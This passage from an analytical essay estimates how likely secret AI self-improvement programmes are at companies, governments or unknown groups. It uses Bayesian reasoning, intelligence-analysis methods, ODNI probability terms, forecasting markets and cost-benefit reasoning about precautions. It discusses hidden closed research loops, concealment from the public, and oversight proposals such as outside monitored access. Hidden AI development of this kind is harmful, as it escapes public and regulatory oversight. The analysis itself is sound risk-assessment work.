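Real indicators overlap less perfectly. Suppose a clampdown has a 72.5% chance of happening with a programme and a 30% chance without one, and each indicator has a 90% chance of appearing during a clampdown and a 10% chance otherwise. Each indicator alone still has a ratio of 2, but all three together have a ratio of only about 2.4, which raises the probability of a programme from 10% to 21%. Further signs of the same clampdown would add almost nothing, because even certainty that it had happened would give a ratio of 72.5 to 30, also about 2.4.

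The general rule is to work out each new ratio on the assumption that the earlier evidence is already known:

combined ratio = ratio of *A* × ratio of *B* given *A* × ratio of *C* given *A* and *B*

For missing papers, this means taking only the companies that hide their budgets and asking how much more common missing papers are at those with a secret programme than at those without one.

Two indicators together can also be stronger evidence than the product of their separate ratios. For example, a laboratory might stop publishing while its electricity use triples. The obvious innocent explanation for the silence is that the laboratory has run out of money, and the obvious one for the electricity is that its business is growing, but few laboratories run out of money while their business grows. If each fact has a 40% chance with a programme and a 20% chance without, each has a ratio of 2,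 and the product is 4. If both together have a 30% chance with a programme and a 2% chance without, the pair has a ratio of 15.

The common indicators at AI companies are weak evidence when combined, even if they are independent. Likelihood ratios of 1.1 for unexplained spending and 1.06 for withheld training methods multiply to about 1.17, which would raise a 10% probability to about 11.5%.

### The parts of the claim

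For there to be a secret programme worth worrying about, four things must be true: hidden work exists, it aims at recursive self-improvement, it is large or advanced enough to matter, and it has left no public trace. Their probabilities multiply, so if each were 80% likely, the chance of all four would be about 41%. The whole claim would then probably be false, even though each part is likely and the added detail might make it sound more convincing.

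Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps. A commenter objected that many of the steps were positively correlated, which makes the chance of all of them happening higher than the product of their separate chances. For example, cheap AI labour and a huge expansion of chip production are more likely to happen together.

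The solution is to estimate the probability of each part assuming the previous ones are true. For a secret programme, this can raise or lower the estimate for the last part. A large project is more likely to leave a trace because it needs more chips and buildings, but a highly automated project needs fewer people who could reveal it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a company can monitor everything its AI workers do and erase their memories, which no human workforce would accept.

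### Estimates for the three hypotheses

The table applies this method to each hypothesis, with low, middle and high values for every part. All the inputs are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably choose different ones.

| Part of the claim (low / middle / high) | Undisclosed company programme | Unacknowledged state programme | Unknown-actor programme |
|---|---|---|---|
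| Hidden work on AI development exists | 90 / 95 / 99% | 40 / 70 / 90% | 50 / 80 / 95% |
| It aims at recursive self-improvement | 90 / 95 / 99% | 5 / 20 / 40% | 30 / 50 / 80% |
| It is large or advanced enough to matter | 10 / 25 / 50% | 10 / 30 / 50% | 0.1 / 1 / 5% |
| It has left no public trace | 50 / 70 / 90% | 60 / 75 / 90% | 30 / 50 / 80% |
| All four parts are true | 4 / 16 / 44% | 0.1 / 3 / 16% | 0.005 / 0.2 / 3% |

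For a company, "enough to matter" means materially further along than it has told the public. The result depends most on how likely this is. Increasing that probability from 10% to 50%, with the other inputs at their middle values, raises the result from 6% to 32%. Whether hidden work exists and what it aims at hardly affect the result, because companies keep some of their progress private and have announced the goal. If one in ten of these hidden gaps concealed a closed loop, in which AI already does most or all of the company's research, the middle estimate would fall from 16% to 1.6%.

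For a state, the result depends most on the probability assigned to its having this aim. Raising that probability from 5% to 40% raises the result from 0.8% to 6%. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across the economy, not to achieve AGI. American agencies mostly buy or adapt commercial models. Both facts suggest a low figure, but they describe general policy, and a secret programme could be an exception. The estimate also counts only projects with enough computing power to train improved successors. Without that requirement, the middle estimate rises to about 10%, because a small and slow government effort would count too.

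The result depends almost entirely on the probability that an unknown group has matched the known developers. Raising that probability from 0.1% to 5% increases the result from 0.02% to 1%. Such a group would need many chips, which is why the table gives it the lowest chance of leaving no trace.

The low and high results are extreme because each would require all four judgements to be wrong in the same direction. If the three hypotheses are independent, the middle estimates imply a 19% chance that at least one is true. Nearly all of that probability comes from the companies.

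The last input already accounts for the lack of public evidence, so also applying the likelihood ratio of silence would count it twice. Strictly, someone who has looked for a trace and found none should divide each product by the probability of finding none. This raises the middle estimate for companies from 16% to 17% and barely changes the other two.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have a well-known procedure for comparing explanations, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which is based on articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter named after the procedure, he called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

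The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then draws a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence. They mark in each cell how consistent the evidence is with the explanation. The analyst removes evidence that fits every explanation equally well, and ranks the explanation with the least evidence against it as the most likely. The analyst then checks how far the result depends on a few critical items, reports the conclusions and lists future observations that could change them.

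For example, a company's six-month delay in releasing its best model fits a secret loop, safety testing, high running costs and fear of copying equally well, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. If the analyst then learned that customers had offered to pay the full running costs, that would count against the cost explanation. The method helps expose evidence that looks suspicious but fits every explanation equally well.

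Analysis of competing hypotheses is less good at producing probabilities. It ranks explanations only by how much evidence contradicts them, and ignores how strongly evidence supports them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out that its results will also depart from Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much more likely than others. If no evidence contradicts either a secret programme or ordinary commercial caution, the method ranks them equally, even if caution was nine times as likely to begin with. It can also count one cause several times. For example, a single clampdown could be counted as three pieces of evidence against the explanation that nothing at the company has changed.

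Dhami and colleagues analysed a trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned the method and had to use it. Four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population of a fictional region. The analysts used 12 clues, such as age and language, to estimate the probability that a detained person belonged to each tribe. Those who used the method were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others and 33 for random guesses.

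The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the trial gave no sign that the method made anyone more accurate. Analysts who used it were much better at judging which clues were informative, but less likely to use the base rates, which were the tribes' shares of the population.

Each analyst's four probabilities should also have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with the method and 154% without it. Rescaling the figures to add up to 100% cut the average error by about a third. People often produce totals that are too high when they split a possibility into parts and estimate each separately. Anyone who estimates the chances of company, state and unknown-actor programmes should therefore check whether the overall chance they imply is believable.

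Other tests have been no more encouraging. In a trial with 191 law students, those who had learned the method judged a suspect's guilt about the same as those who hadn't. In another, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets compared pairs of hypotheses without instruction in the method. Two-thirds weighed evidence both for and against each hypothesis, and only a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone, the habit Heuer wanted to correct.

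People in these experiments received the hypotheses in advance. In real cases the hardest part may be thinking of the right explanation, as it was with Iraq's behaviour before 2003. A procedure that starts with a list of alternatives could help here. The matrix seems more useful for finding explanations than for deciding how probable they are.

### A standard vocabulary for probability

The American standard for expressing uncertainty in intelligence reports grew partly out of the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of those weapons used language about confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly, and a 2007 directive put that requirement into practice.

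The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), assigns a range to each of seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

By the middle estimates, an undisclosed company programme is "very unlikely", and there is "almost no chance" that an unacknowledged state programme exists on a scale that matters. The estimate for an unknown actor is 0.2%, which the vocabulary has no term for.

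"Almost no chance" sounds more certain than the evidence about governments warrants. ODNI deals with this by separating how likely an event is from confidence in the basis for the judgement, and it forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. An analyst could write that there is almost no chance of such a state programme, then add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is low because outsiders cannot inspect classified laboratories.

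### What forecasters have estimated

Several published forecasts address related but different questions. In Metaculus' *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours* (2021), forecasters estimate how long before the system became publicly known historians will conclude it came online. An early median was 1,126 hours (47 days), with a 16% probability of more than 10,000 hours (about 14 months). A later median, from 65 forecasters, was 1,334 hours (56 days), and the middle half of the distribution ran from 11 days to nearly eight months.

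The probability that a hidden AGI exists now depends both on how likely AGI is to arrive and on how long it would stay hidden. If AGI had a 20% chance of arriving in a given year and stayed hidden for 56 days, the chance that it existed unseen on any particular day that year would average about 3%. With a delay of nine months, the top of Daniel Kokotajlo's range for new capabilities, the average would be 15%. The 20% is invented, and AGI is not the same as a closed research loop, so these figures can't confirm the estimates for companies.

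A question on Manifold, a prediction site where people trade mostly with play money, was closer to the popular suspicion. In *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025 that a major AI…*, traders bet on whether it would emerge that a leading laboratory had believed it had AGI before October 2023. At one point they put the chance at 5%. That figure is the chance that the secret existed multiplied by the chance that, if it did, it would come out in time. If traders thought such a secret had a 50% chance of coming out, their 5% would imply a 10% chance that it existed.

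Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) gave a 10% chance that the group would be part of a government project, and a later reading gave 11%. Like the 34% from the workshop on government-led projects, which defined the system differently, these figures are about who will develop the system first, not whether anyone is working in secret.

Forecasters also expect governments to try to build AGI. In one reading of Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020), the median date was June 2027. This is consistent with the 11%, since a project launched in 2027 may start too late to come first, and it could be entirely public.

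Forecasting questions about secrets are hard to score. *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project?* (Barnett, 2020) attracted 90 forecasters, whose combined estimate was June 2021. It closed in May 2022 as "Ambiguous". On Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, a trader complained that such projects tend to be secret, so any decision that none existed would be controversial. Forecasters who wrongly dismiss a secret programme may never find out, so it is difficult to learn whose estimates to trust.

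### Do the numbers give false precision?

The result of multiplying four guesses is still a guess, though a figure such as "3%" can look like a measurement. The range for a state programme runs from 0.1% to 16%, so the highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest. Some practitioners object even to standard words for probability. An article in The Cipher Brief calls the seven-point scale "restrictive and cumbersome", and its author recalls debates over whether something was likely or very likely. The Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a CIA history that describes the effort as a struggle.

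An estimate without a number is still a guess. In the CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent argues that analysts estimating whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia had a duty to decide how likely an attack was, then find language that conveyed exactly that judgement. Vague words make this difficult. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* calls one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible". ODNI defines "unlikely" as 20% to 45%, but another reader might take it to mean 5%. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* defends numerical forecasts for the same reason.

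Numbers also show where people disagree. Two people who put the probability of a state programme at 1% and 6% may agree about everything except whether a government would want AI systems to build their own successors. They could then look for evidence about that instead of arguing about data centres. But discussion alone may not bring them closer. In the workshop on government-led projects, participants' estimates changed very little after three hours of structured debate.

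The objection is strongest for the unknown-actor programme. Its middle estimate of 0.2% rests largely on a guess that 1% of such efforts could match the leading companies, and there are no past cases to test that guess against. The figure therefore adds little to the judgement that the probability is small.

### How much precaution does a small probability justify?

How much to do about a possible secret programme depends on how probable it is, how much harm it could cause, how much a precaution would reduce that harm, and what drawbacks the precaution has. ODNI considers it particularly important to assess alternative explanations when "low probability events could produce high-impact results".

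Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state programme has a 3% chance of existing and, if it exists, a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. Inspections that halved the danger would prevent an average of

0.03 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $150 million

of damage a year. They would be worth paying for at $100 million a year, though the programme almost certainly doesn't exist. If the probability of a programme were 1%, they would prevent only $50 million of damage and would not be worth the cost. The estimate still matters, but the point at which precaution becomes sensible can be far below 50%.

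A 3% probability might justify a channel for whistleblowers, but accusing a particular laboratory or imposing sanctions on a country would need much stronger evidence.

Some precautions would do little harm if no programme exists. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo suggests that chief executives publicly promise not to train AGI in secret, even if doing so proves possible. He also wants companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He accepts that openness would let some dangerous people learn things sooner, but thinks the benefits outweigh this risk.

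A precaution can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* warns that overconfident claims about an imminent government project could lead other countries to start their own. If a government responded to a 3% probability of a secret programme by secretly building a rival laboratory, a secret programme would then exist even if the original suspicion was wrong.
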